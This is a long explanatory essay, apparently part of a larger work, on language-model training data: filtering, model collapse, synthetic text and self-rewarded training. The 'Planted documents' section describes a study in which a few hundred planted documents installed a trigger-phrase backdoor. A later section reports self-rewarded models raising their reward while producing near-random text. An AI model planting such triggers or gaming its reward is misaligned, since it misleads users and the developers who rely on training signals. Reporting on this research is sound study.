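Patel and Han had to compare models by test scores because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text. Most of the tests were multiple-choice questions, and a filter that favours educational pages may favour pages that resemble exams. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work in which a quality classifier improved test scores without improving the model's predictions of high-quality text. Part of the 12.0-fold gain may therefore come from training text that more closely resembles the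 tests.

### When strict filtering backfires

Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, which is tiny by current standards. Mohri and colleagues tested what happens when computing is plentiful and text is scarce. They applied each of the five filters to 670 million tokens of raw web text, then trained models of different sizes on the raw text and each filtered version for increasingly long runs. For the smallest model, filtering was clearly better. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw text eventually beat all five filtered versions.

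Repetition is a large part of the reason. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so a long training run repeated the same pages hundreds of times, while the raw text still had new material for the model to learn. Even when Mohri and colleagues applied the strictest filter to seven times as much text, training on the raw text worked better.

This is not yet a reason for leading companies to stop filtering. Training on raw text took more computing to overtake training on filtered text as the amount of raw text grew. A model with 1 billion parameters had to read 670 million tokens of raw text about once to overtake one trained on RefinedWeb, but it had to read 10 billion tokens about ten times. Extending the trend to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues expect raw text to overtake filtered text at around 10³⁰ operations. That is some 2,000 times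 their estimate for the largest training runs, and the extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in the amount of text.

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that fresh unfiltered text beat strictly filtered text that had to be repeated, but concluded that moderate filtering with some repetition would probably beat both. It also found that repetition harms mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, more than ordinary models. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), however, models with 350 million parameters did better on strictly filtered German text, even with repetition, than on a random selection. Differences in how often the text was repeated probably explain much of the disagreement.

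### Whether filters remove falsehoods

A filter can improve a model's test scores without making its text any truer. Let p be the share of statements about some question that are right. If a filter keeps a fraction t of the right statements and a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of right statements afterwards is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 90% of the statements about a question are correct, and a filter keeps 30% of the correct ones. If it also keeps 30% of the wrong ones, the share that is correct stays at 90%. If it keeps only 10% of the wrong ones, that share rises to 96%. But if the wrong statements appear on polished, educational-looking pages and the filter keeps 60% of them, the share falls to 82%. Mohri and colleagues also find that filtering helps on a question only when the filter keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong statements than of the correct ones. Filtering rules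 about repetition and common words have no obvious connection with truth.

Mohri and colleagues also checked how much false text there was to remove. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Most pages did neither. Among the rest, supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least ten to one in every subject. This suggests that a model that follows the majority of the web will usually be right about textbook facts. But the check was brief, and it covered questions that experts had settled long ago, which we would expect the web to get right.

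### Planted documents

A ten-to-one ratio of correct pages to wrong ones is reassuring only if the wrong pages are ordinary mistakes. Someone can also write pages specifically to mislead a model, and it seems natural to assume that these would have little effect in a large enough body of text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that corrupting a large model takes about as many planted documents as corrupting a small one. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained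 on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Nobody knows whether the number of planted pages needed stays constant for models far beyond 13 billion parameters. Making a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase is also very different from giving it a false belief. The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else, so no other page counteracted the planted ones, but millions of pages would contradict a planted claim that Paris is in Spain. The finding is more worrying for obscure subjects, where a few hundred coordinated pages might be most of what has been written. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour.

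### Musk's plan to rewrite the record

A developer could also try to correct bad pages instead of removing them. In June 2025 Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would use its model Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain Grok on the result. Business Today (2025) reports that he also asked users to send "divisive facts" for training, meaning statements that are politically incorrect but, in his view, true.

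The closest public counterpart to this plan is Grokipedia, a Grok-written encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025. It shows how Grok rewrites an existing reference work, but not how well a model trained on the result would perform.

Much of Grokipedia does not correct Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia and found that many articles closely followed Wikipedia's. Grok's rewriting was concentrated in Wikipedia's highest-quality articles, especially biographies and articles on politics, society and history. Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, with dozens of citations to the neo-Nazi site Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars.

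Later studies agree about Grokipedia's sourcing. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared 200 articles on core topics in September 2026 and found that in 88% of the pairs, academic works made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) describes a comparison of nearly 18,000 pairs. Many Grokipedia articles resembled Wikipedia's, but a substantial minority differed markedly in style, sources and political leaning. Taha Yasseri, who led that study, told PsyPost that encyclopedias like Grokipedia "selectively reshape existing knowledge" and do not systematically correct it.

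These studies measure similarity, sourcing and slant, not error rates, so Grok may have fixed more mistakes than it added. But it certainly added some. PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist copied Wikipedia's text and inserted a statement that her father had died in May 2021, citing a 2017 ranking of Canadian rock songs. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, summarizes early research as finding numerous factual errors where Grokipedia departs from Wikipedia.

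### How a corrector's mistakes spread

Even a corrector much better than Grok could make the record less useful for training. If 101 independent pages are each right 60% of the time, the majority answer is right about 98% of the time. If a corrector that is right 95% of the time then rewrites all the pages, each page becomes far more accurate, but all 101 give the corrector's answer, so the majority is right only 95% of the time.

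A corrector does help where people share a misconception, because the majority is wrong. But a model trained on the same text is most likely to share the mistake on these questions. A corrector relying on the medical consensus in 1980 would probably have deleted the stray reports of bacteria in the stomach as errors.

A single corrector also tends to repeat the same kind of mistake, and a model can learn that pattern. Krestnikov tested the effect of predictable errors using mathematics problems that each had about 17 possible wrong solutions. When the wrong solution in the training text was chosen at random, models gave the correct solution a probability of about 55%. When it was chosen from the same list by a rule the models could learn, that probability fell to about 43%. The models still gave the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one chosen by the rule.

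Developers can limit the damage by keeping the original pages, labelling the corrected versions, and using several correctors that don't share training data. They can also have the corrector change only what it can check against independent evidence. Deleting the originals is the riskiest step, since later, better models would have nothing to compare the corrections with.

### Popular falsehoods

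The low temperature that removes scattered mistakes in chess can make a model less accurate on ordinary questions. If most pages on a subject repeat a myth, a pretrained model at low temperature will repeat it almost every time.

Early models behaved much like this. Stephanie Lin and colleagues introduced the TruthfulQA questions in 2021. The best model they tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Krestnikov regards the experiments with a consistent false rule as a controlled version of the same problem.

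Later training has changed how models answer, but it is hard to say how often today's best models still repeat popular falsehoods. TruthfulQA is a poor guide, because its questions and answers have been public since 2021 and may well be in the models' training text. Most of its myths also have widely available corrections, so a model can do well by relying on more accurate pages. A harder test would use a mistake that nearly every source shared when the training text was written. For example, researchers could train a model only on text from before 1980 and ask it what causes stomach ulcers.

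## Does training on model-written text help or harm?

Suppose one statement in every thousand in a body of text records a particular fact, such as a rare drug's side effect. A model learns the proportions in the text perfectly and writes 1,000 statements. Each has a 99.9% chance of being about something else, so the chance that all 1,000 omit the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they do, a successor trained only on those statements can't learn the fact or pass it on to later generations.

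If the fact survives, it faces the same risk in the next generation. Common facts almost never disappear in one step, but their share drifts from generation to generation, and for some it reaches zero.

| Share of statements that record the fact | Chance that the first 1,000 statements omit it | Chance of losing it within ten generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 18% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.7% | 42% |
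| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 84% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 98% |

These losses come from chance alone, since every model in the example copies its sample perfectly. A larger sample makes any given fact less likely to be lost. A set of 10,000 statements would omit the drug's side effect only about once in 22,000 attempts. But there are always rarer facts, and a fact that appears on average once in a billion statements again has a 37% chance of being left out of a sample that size.

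### The experiment that began the debate

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed something similar in a real language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They further trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next generation on the results. They ran the whole experiment five times.

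When the training data included none of the original articles, the models' average perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and its inverse is the typical probability the models gave the correct token, which fell from 5% to about 3.6%. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance got only slightly worse.

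In one sample, the first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with muddled sentences about architecture. By generation nine, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later models wrote more of the text that the first model was most likely to produce, but also some that it would almost never have produced. In collapse, therefore, rare content disappears and new errors build up.

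The design probably made the first kind worse. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations and so removes unusual wording before chance has any effect. The model was also tiny, and no developer has reason to discard all the original text. The milder result with 10% of the articles already suggested the critics' next objection.

### Adding to the original text

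Machine-written pages are added to the human-written ones on the web and do not replace them. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared adding with replacing by training small models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories totalling 470 million tokens. Each model wrote a new set of the same size, and the next model trained either on the new stories alone or on the original stories plus everything that all the earlier models had written. The table shows the loss of the smallest model, with 9 million parameters.

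| Training text | Generation 1 | Generation 4 | Generation 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the latest model's stories | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, with a larger set each time | 1.82 | 2.18 | not reported |
| Only the latest model's stories, written at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Original stories plus all model-written ones | 1.82 | 1.74 | not reported |

Larger models, with up to 126 million parameters, followed the same pattern. The slight improvement in the last row may be partly because later models trained for more steps as the collection grew. The second row shows that writing more text slows the damage but doesn't stop it.

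A low temperature made chess models stronger than their teachers, but the third row shows its drawback. It removes all but the most likely text, which is harmless when a person reads one answer but severely damages a model trained on nothing else.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also explained the difference mathematically, for a much simpler model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation replaces the data, it adds a full dose of new error, so after n generations the error is n times its original size. If the data accumulate, the i-th generation's contribution makes up only 1/i of the total. Squared error shrinks with the square of that share, so the error after n generations is

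1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times its original size. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With larger and larger sets of purely synthetic data, the multiple is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows slowly but without limit. After 100 generations the three multiples are 100, 1.6 and 5.2.

Accumulation worked less well in models that generate pictures of faces, where the error still rose, though much more slowly, and details such as glasses became rarer. In the main experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories. Access to the data they were meant to learn protected the later models, whether a person or a model had written that data.

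### A dispute partly about words

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues replied in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that mixing real data with synthetic data is not enough to prevent collapse. In their analysis, as little as 1% synthetic data can eventually stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

The reason is that a model can average away random errors but not a consistent difference between synthetic data and reality. For their simplest model, once the training set is very large, the error that remains is roughly

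p² × D

where p is the synthetic share and D measures how far the synthetic data differ from the real data. With p at 1%, the remaining error is one ten-thousandth of what purely synthetic data would leave. At 30% it is 9%. So the claim about 1% is correct, but the floor it describes is very low unless the synthetic data are terrible. It would matter most to a developer who wanted to keep reducing error indefinitely, as the builder of a superintelligence presumably would.

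These two papers hardly contradict each other, because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term to mean that error grows without limit over the generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it to mean that more data no longer helps. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found eight definitions in use. Some include any increase in error, while others include only the disappearance of rare content or the appearance of invented content.

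How quickly a model collapses also depends on the definition of collapse. *Position* (2025) calculates how long it takes before a model that learns only from its predecessor's samples can produce only one output. The expected number of generations grows in proportion to the sample size, so with billions of samples, total collapse is not a present threat. But the drug's side effect can disappear in the first generation, long before anyone would say the model had collapsed.

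### How little real text is enough

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) found in *Lost in Retraining* that a single outside data point in each round of training can be enough to prevent collapse. This appears to be the study behind news coverage in 2026. In June, Caswell (2026) wrote in *The internet is full of AI slop* that even tiny amounts of human data might keep AI from degrading. A French report, *Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?* (2026), cited *Physical Review Letters* as its source.

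Even among a million synthetic examples, one real example has the same long-run influence as it would among fewer. A larger synthetic sample dilutes the real example, but it also makes the random shifts between generations smaller, and these two effects cancel.

But a model can avoid collapse and still be inaccurate. If the true source gives answer A to a question 70% of the time and the model gets one outside answer per round, the formula that Jangjoo and colleagues derive implies that the model's share of A varies around 70% with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. The share often comes close to 100% but doesn't stay there permanently. A hundred outside answers per round would reduce the standard deviation to about 3 points. And a single outside statement per round would mention the drug's side effect only once in a thousand generations.

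The proof covers exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the coin toss, and assumes far more data points than the model has adjustable numbers. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks work under very different conditions, and that even among simple models the outcome depends on the details.

In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) study a situation closer to collecting text from the web. Each round adds a batch of real and synthetic data to a growing pool, and the learner cannot tell them apart. They assume that the real data follow a bell curve in any number of dimensions and that the learner estimates its centre and spread.

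The estimates approach the truth exactly when a certain sum grows without limit. Each round adds one term to the sum, which is the share of real data in the new batch multiplied by the batch's share of the whole pool. Any fixed share of real data meets this condition, and so does one that shrinks slowly enough. The condition is stricter than the one for Zenil's mixing rule because the pool keeps everything, so each new batch is a smaller part of it. If no fresh real data ever arrive, the condition fails, but the expected squared error of the centre still never exceeds twice its initial value.

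The speed of learning matters more in practice. If real data make up more than half of each batch, the estimate of the centre improves about as fast as it would with real data alone. Below one half, progress slows sharply. If the batches are equal in size and a fraction r of each is real, with r below one half, the squared error eventually shrinks in proportion to t^(−2r), where t is the number of rounds.

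| Real share of each new batch | Growth in the pool needed to halve the squared error |
| --- | --- |
| More than half | 2 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 10% | 32 times |
| 1% | about 10¹⁵ times |

A 1% share of real data therefore avoids collapse in theory but makes learning too slow to be practical. If the calculation carried over to language models, the web of 2026 would still be safe, since roughly a third of its newer pages show signs of machine writing. Developers would also have good reason to detect and remove machine-written text before its share passes one half.

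Other assumptions lead to other requirements. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) guarantees that models stay within a fixed distance of a stable state only when the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives an example with no fresh real data, in which every generation adds a small error in the same direction. The final estimate stays accurate if the amount of synthetic data grows faster than the square of the generation number, so generation 100 would need over 10,000 times as much as the first. Slower growth fails because the errors add up.

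### Rewriting web pages

All these experiments treat synthetic text as a contaminant in training data. Developers also produce it on purpose, and one of the simplest methods is to have a model rewrite existing pages more clearly.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues tested this at Meta by training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters rewrote unfiltered web pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. For comparison, the same model wrote textbook chapters from only keywords or an outline taken from the web.

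At the larger data sizes, training on a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than training on web text alone. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on the originals, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text settled at about 30%, while the best share of textbooks was often below 5% for small models and rose with scale.

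Pages rewritten by a model with 8 billion parameters were better training text than those from one with 3 billion, but surprisingly, a model with 70 billion did no better, and its Wikipedia-style pages were consistently worse. This is probably because a rewriter takes its facts from the original page, so it needs to be competent but doesn't need to know much. But a model that writes a textbook from a few keywords has to rely on what it learned in training, so its mistakes and gaps in knowledge end up in the text.

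Kang and colleagues also estimated the lowest loss each mixture could reach with unlimited text and an unlimited model. The estimated loss was lower for every mixture of web and synthetic text than for web text alone, contrary to what the theory of strong collapse would suggest. Similarity to the test material can't easily explain this, because the word frequencies of ordinary web text were closer to those of the tests.

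The ordinary web text in the comparison was unfiltered, so some of the gain from rewriting may come from cleaning up pages that a good filter would have removed. The study also covers only one round of training and measures loss, which doesn't show whether the rewriter introduced falsehoods. A high share of synthetic text worked less well for larger models, so the best mix for a small model may not suit a frontier one.

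### Getting more from a small collection

A company may have a few hundred documents that it wants a model to know thoroughly. Training on them directly works badly because models learn little from each example. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, describes EntiGraph, a method that expands such a collection into a much larger one.

A model first lists the people, places and ideas in a document. It then writes a new text about how the document relates two or three of them, and repeats this for other combinations. Thirty items make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so a short document can yield hundreds of different texts. None should contain facts that the document lacks, but they spell out connections that a reader would otherwise have to work out.

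In the main test, GPT-4 expanded 265 articles and stories from about 1.3 million tokens to 455 million. After training on the expanded text, a model with 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions about the documents without access to them. Its accuracy rose from about 39% to 56%. Training on the original documents alone did not help, and training on simple rewrites raised accuracy only to about 43%.

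The student must have learned a good deal from the documents, rather than just absorbing what GPT-4 already knew. GPT-4, which wrote the training text and is a much stronger model, scored only about 51% on the questions without the documents. Its writing ability did help, by presenting their contents in a form the student could absorb.

Yang's second method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, doesn't need a stronger model to write the text. Ordinary pretraining treats documents separately and makes little use of the relations between them. This method finds pairs of related documents, such as two articles about the same city, and trains the model to write the second from the first. The model then writes new documents from those across the whole collection, and pretraining continues on the real and new documents together.

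In tests of models with 3 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, this method beat repeating the same real text with the same amount of computing. It achieved a substantial part of the improvement gained by training on 20 times as much unique human text. The gain came from structure already in the collection, which supports the view that computation can help a model learn more from a fixed body of text. It does not show that the model learned facts missing from that text.

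### What old outputs can contain

The essayist Gwern argues in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* that even text left over from older models can be worth learning from, for three main reasons.

Old outputs may reflect data that a new model cannot get. According to Gwern, OpenAI has said that it deleted the original training sets of GPT-3, so GPT-3's writing may preserve traces of books that its successors were never trained on. A user may also have given a model private documents and published only the resulting summary. Such traces are hard to tell from inventions. If GPT-3's output mentioned an obscure battle that no surviving source describes, a successor could not determine whether the battle came from GPT-3's training data or was made up.

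People also add information when they choose what to publish. Picking the best of 1,024 samples adds at most 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. That is little for one document, but a million such choices could provide up to 10 million bits about what people consider good. Corrections are even more useful, since they show both the mistake and the right answer. How much this improves accuracy depends on why people chose the text. It helps when an engineer publishes the one program that worked, but not when someone shares the funniest of ten false stories.

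Finally, an output can store the result of a long computation. A model can learn to play fast chess decently by studying games from Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero defeated, without repeating Stockfish's searches. Likewise, a model might try hundreds of approaches to a problem before it finds one that works, and its successor can start from that approach.

The work on growing pools suggests that a large synthetic share can slow learning badly even when all the real data remain. Gwern dismisses the collapse experiments as irrelevant to real training because no developer throws away all its real data, but that objection holds only for the most extreme experiments. The benefits Gwern describes also depend on how the text was produced, and a web page seldom shows whether an expert chose its text from many drafts or a spammer posted the first one.

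### A developer that avoids imitation

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes the opposite policy. Microsoft pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human text and code. It used no text from language models in pretraining and tried to remove AI-written pages from what it collected. It also refused to train on the outputs of other companies' models.

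Microsoft AI's principle is that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". The company accepts that imitating a stronger model is faster, but argues that the resulting ability is less robust and harder to steer, which makes it a poor base for long reinforcement learning. Its finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a difficult high-school mathematics exam, and Microsoft AI describes it as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on many tests.

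These scores show that a model can be strong without synthetic text in pretraining, but not that adding some would have made it worse. The policy may also have commercial advantages, since the company presents its training data as clean and fit for business customers.

The policy also applies only to part of the training. In reinforcement learning, MAI-Thinking-1 learned from feedback on its own attempts at problems. The developers also used self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own outputs. So they were willing to use the model's own writing once it had been tested in some way, but they wanted human text to be the foundation.

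### What separates help from harm

Keeping the original text is the best-supported protection. It kept loss from rising in the story experiments, and Meta's rewritten pages helped only when mixed with ordinary ones. But it mainly prevents damage. When stories by earlier models were added to the original text, later models had about the same loss as the first, because nobody had selected the stories and the models that wrote them had no extra information.

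A stronger or better-informed writer can add something, as GPT-4 did when it drew out the connections in a few hundred documents. This helps anyone building a smaller or more specialized model, but it helps much less at the frontier, where a developer has no stronger model to learn from. Bootstrapped pretraining partly overcomes that limit, but only by drawing more from text the developer already has.

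The remaining option is selection, which can improve a model even when no stronger one exists, as in the earlier example of a program that filtered solutions to equations. Proof checkers and test programs can select answers for some mathematics and code. There is often no such program for a legal argument or a new theory of ageing, and the easiest alternative is to have the model evaluate its own answer.

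## Can a model judge its own answers without an outside check?

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as it was with Cole's factors. If a model recognizes right answers more reliably than it produces them, it could write many answers, keep the ones it judges correct, and train on those without outside help.

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, then rereads its answers and accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right ones and 24 wrong ones, so 57% of the answers it keeps are right, up from 40%. This increase of 17 percentage points is the generation-verification gap, the improvement a model gets from selecting among its answers by its own judgement. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

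With a perfect check, the model could keep trying until an answer passed. The chance that five tries are all wrong is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so it would find a right answer within five tries about 92% of the time. Extra tries hardly help with the imperfect check, because however many answers the model writes, one picked at random from those it accepts is right only 57% of the time.

Repeating the training might raise accuracy further. If the successor is right 57% of the time and its check works as well as before, the next round would bring it to 73% and the one after to 84%. But the check may accept the same wrong answers every time. A successor trained on the accepted answers would then write only answers that pass, and its accuracy would stay at 57%. Schaul's condition that feedback must keep matching an observer's judgement is hard to meet when a model judges its own answers.

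### What a majority vote rewards

A model can also judge its answers by answering the same question many times and treating the most common answer as correct. It then trains towards that answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that in an idealized version of this method, each round of training multiplies the odds of the most common answer by a fixed factor.

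If a model gives its most common answer 40% of the time and each round of training doubles the odds of that answer, the odds go from 40 to 60 to 80 to 60 in the first round, which is 57%. The share rises to 73% and then 84% in the next two rounds. These percentages are the same as before, but they now measure how often the model gives its most common answer, whether or not it is right. Training makes the model more accurate if that answer is right, but otherwise it removes the right answers that the model used to give occasionally.

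He and colleagues proved that such a model eventually always gives its initial favourite answer, as long as the favourite stays the same during training and each step makes it more likely. They found that rewards based on a model's confidence have much the same effect.

### A program that trained on its own beliefs

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried something similar in January 2010, when they started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) and left it to read the web day and night. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its first 67 days.

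NELL began with 10 to 15 examples for each of 123 categories, such as cities and baked goods, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team. It searched 500 million web pages for phrases that appeared with these examples, such as "mayor of X" for cities, and used the phrases to find new candidates. It accepted the candidates with the strongest support as beliefs, then trained on its beliefs to find more phrases. People only approved or rejected some of the rules it proposed, for a few minutes at a time.

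NELL collected 242,453 beliefs. The researchers checked a random sample of 100 from each third of the run.

| Rounds of reading and training | New beliefs | Share correct in the sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

Samples of 100 can easily be off by several points, but not by enough to explain this decline. One cause is that NELL found the easiest facts first, and another is that its mistakes led to more mistakes. For example, NELL correctly classified cookies as baked goods. It then found web sentences about cookies being enabled in a browser and inferred that "X are enabled in" is a sign of a baked good. That phrase led it to "persistent cookies". A second part of the program, which classified phrases by their form, accepted this one because it ended in "cookies", so NELL recorded persistent cookies as a baked good.

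NELL's designers had wanted several components that make different errors, for the same reason that the jury theorem needs independent voters. But here one ambiguous word caused errors in two components at once. This early version also never withdrew a belief, so NELL could keep learning bad phrases from a false one. In the samples, record labels stayed 100% correct throughout, while card games fell from 40% correct to 20% to zero as NELL took in spam from gambling sites.

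NELL's reading did improve in later years, by a different measure based on its most confident predictions. By then people had flagged tens of thousands of its mistakes and the researchers had added new components, so the later results can't show how well it would have done without this help. By July 2017 it held about 117 million beliefs, only about 3% of them with high confidence. It still made systematic errors, such as a strong belief that phrases ending in "layer", including "cloud layer", name positions in sport.

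NELL could read new information on the web every day, but it lacked a reliable way to reject what it had misunderstood.

### How well language models check themselves

Language models understand far more than NELL did, so they might judge their own work better. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models from several families each write 128 answers to every question and grade their own answers. On school mathematics, keeping the highest-rated answers usually improved the results of medium and large models, but under nearly all grading methods it did not help the smallest models.

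The researchers also tested the models on 288 small sudoku puzzles with four rows and four columns. They expected a large gap because anyone who knows the rules can check a finished sudoku. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, did improve, from about 9% correct to 26%. Versions with up to 7 billion parameters gained essentially nothing, because they couldn't carry out even this simple check.

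On 3,610 trivia questions, letting a model choose among its own guesses changed accuracy by less than one percentage point at every model size. The largest model was already right 41% of the time, but rereading its guesses hardly helped it pick out the right ones.

Song and colleagues also repeated the process on school mathematics, training each model on the answers it had approved. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 billion parameters as for one with 72 billion. The models' answers also became less varied. Training made a model more likely to find the right answer when given a few tries, but less likely when given many. It had probably rejected some rare correct answers along with the mistakes.

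The study tested models from 2024, and current ones are much better at checking mathematics. But they may still face a problem it found, which is that with the same grader, the gap narrowed as the model writing the answers became stronger, because its mistakes were harder to detect. A model that relies on its own judgement therefore has to improve at checking answers as fast as it improves at writing them. This may be possible, since larger models closed a larger share of the distance to perfect accuracy under certain grading methods.

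### Training on agreement and confidence

Song and colleagues mostly had models filter finished answers. In 2025, several groups went further and used the model's own assessments of its answers as the reward in reinforcement learning, where they affect every step of training.

The best-known method is test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on the test questions without seeing the answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answer each AIME 2024 question 64 times, and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. The model's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. The method worked less well where the model knew less. On another set of mathematics problems, a smaller model improved from 26% to 71% at the easiest level, but only from 22% to 39% at the hardest. The larger model's score on graduate-level science questions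 fell slightly.

The AIME result looks odd, because at the start the most common answer was right on only 37% of the questions. Scattered wrong answers help to explain it. Suppose that in ten attempts at a problem, two give the answer 7, one gives the right answer, 5, and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The vote picks 7, so training wrongly rewards the two 7s and wrongly gives nothing to the 5, but it correctly gives nothing to the rest. Counted this way, 92% of the first rewards on AIME were correct. This figure makes the rewards look better than they were, because the few errors include every reward that pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer.

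*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Intuitor, a method that rewards a model's confidence directly instead of using votes. At each token, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's probabilities are from an even spread over all possible tokens, then averages the results over the answer. If there were only two possible tokens, a 50–50 prediction would score 0, a 90–10 prediction 0.51 and a 99–1 prediction 1.61.

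The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, using three different rewards. The table shows the percentage of test questions it then got right.

| What training rewarded | School arithmetic | Harder mathematics | Writing code | Predicting a program's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| The correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
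| The most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Confidence | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

The model did nearly as well in mathematics without access to the correct answers as with it. Rewarding confidence gave the best results on code, possibly because it rewards the whole line of reasoning and not only the final answer. If such gains continued indefinitely, outside checks would be convenient but not necessary.

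### Why the gains do not last

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model when its answer matched the one it gave most often across repeated attempts at the same problem. On two sets of mathematics problems, it reached about the same peak accuracy as a model trained on correct answers. On a third set of about 17,000 problems, it improved for 400 to 600 steps and then got worse, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving. Its reward rose sharply as its accuracy fell. By the end, it wrote strings of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

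If a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself, it can earn the highest possible reward by answering 42 to every question, which is easier to learn than mathematics.

He and colleagues then tested five rewards based on agreement or confidence on a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, tuning the settings for each reward. Nearly every version improved and later declined. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. How it failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Two rewards for predictable text led the model to repeat itself.

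They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time to see whether it was correcting its errors. On 22 of them, it only became surer of the answer it already preferred. On the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

Training by majority vote stayed stable with 128 or fewer problems but collapsed with 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation. Suppose a model answers many yes-or-no questions and leans towards yes on half of them. Some of its parameters affect only one question, while others affect them all, such as a general preference for saying yes. Each question supplies only a small part of the training, but all of them affect the shared preference. If the model happens to say yes slightly more often overall, this preference can grow and turn the no answers into yes before the individual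 questions have settled.

In Ding's simplified model, the number of questions needed for collapse is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the shared influence, so doubling that influence cuts the number to about a quarter. Experiments with a small neural network support the explanation, since removing the shared preference prevented collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back. But when Ding rewarded the network for keeping a balance between its answers, the instability moved to another shared pattern and accuracy still suffered.

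If developers have some questions with known answers, they can use them to tell when to stop training, before the decline. They would have no such warning for questions that nobody can answer yet.

### Random rewards and hidden ability

Ding also mentions earlier research by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards improved some models. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they can't have taught the models any mathematics. They must have led the models to use abilities they already had.

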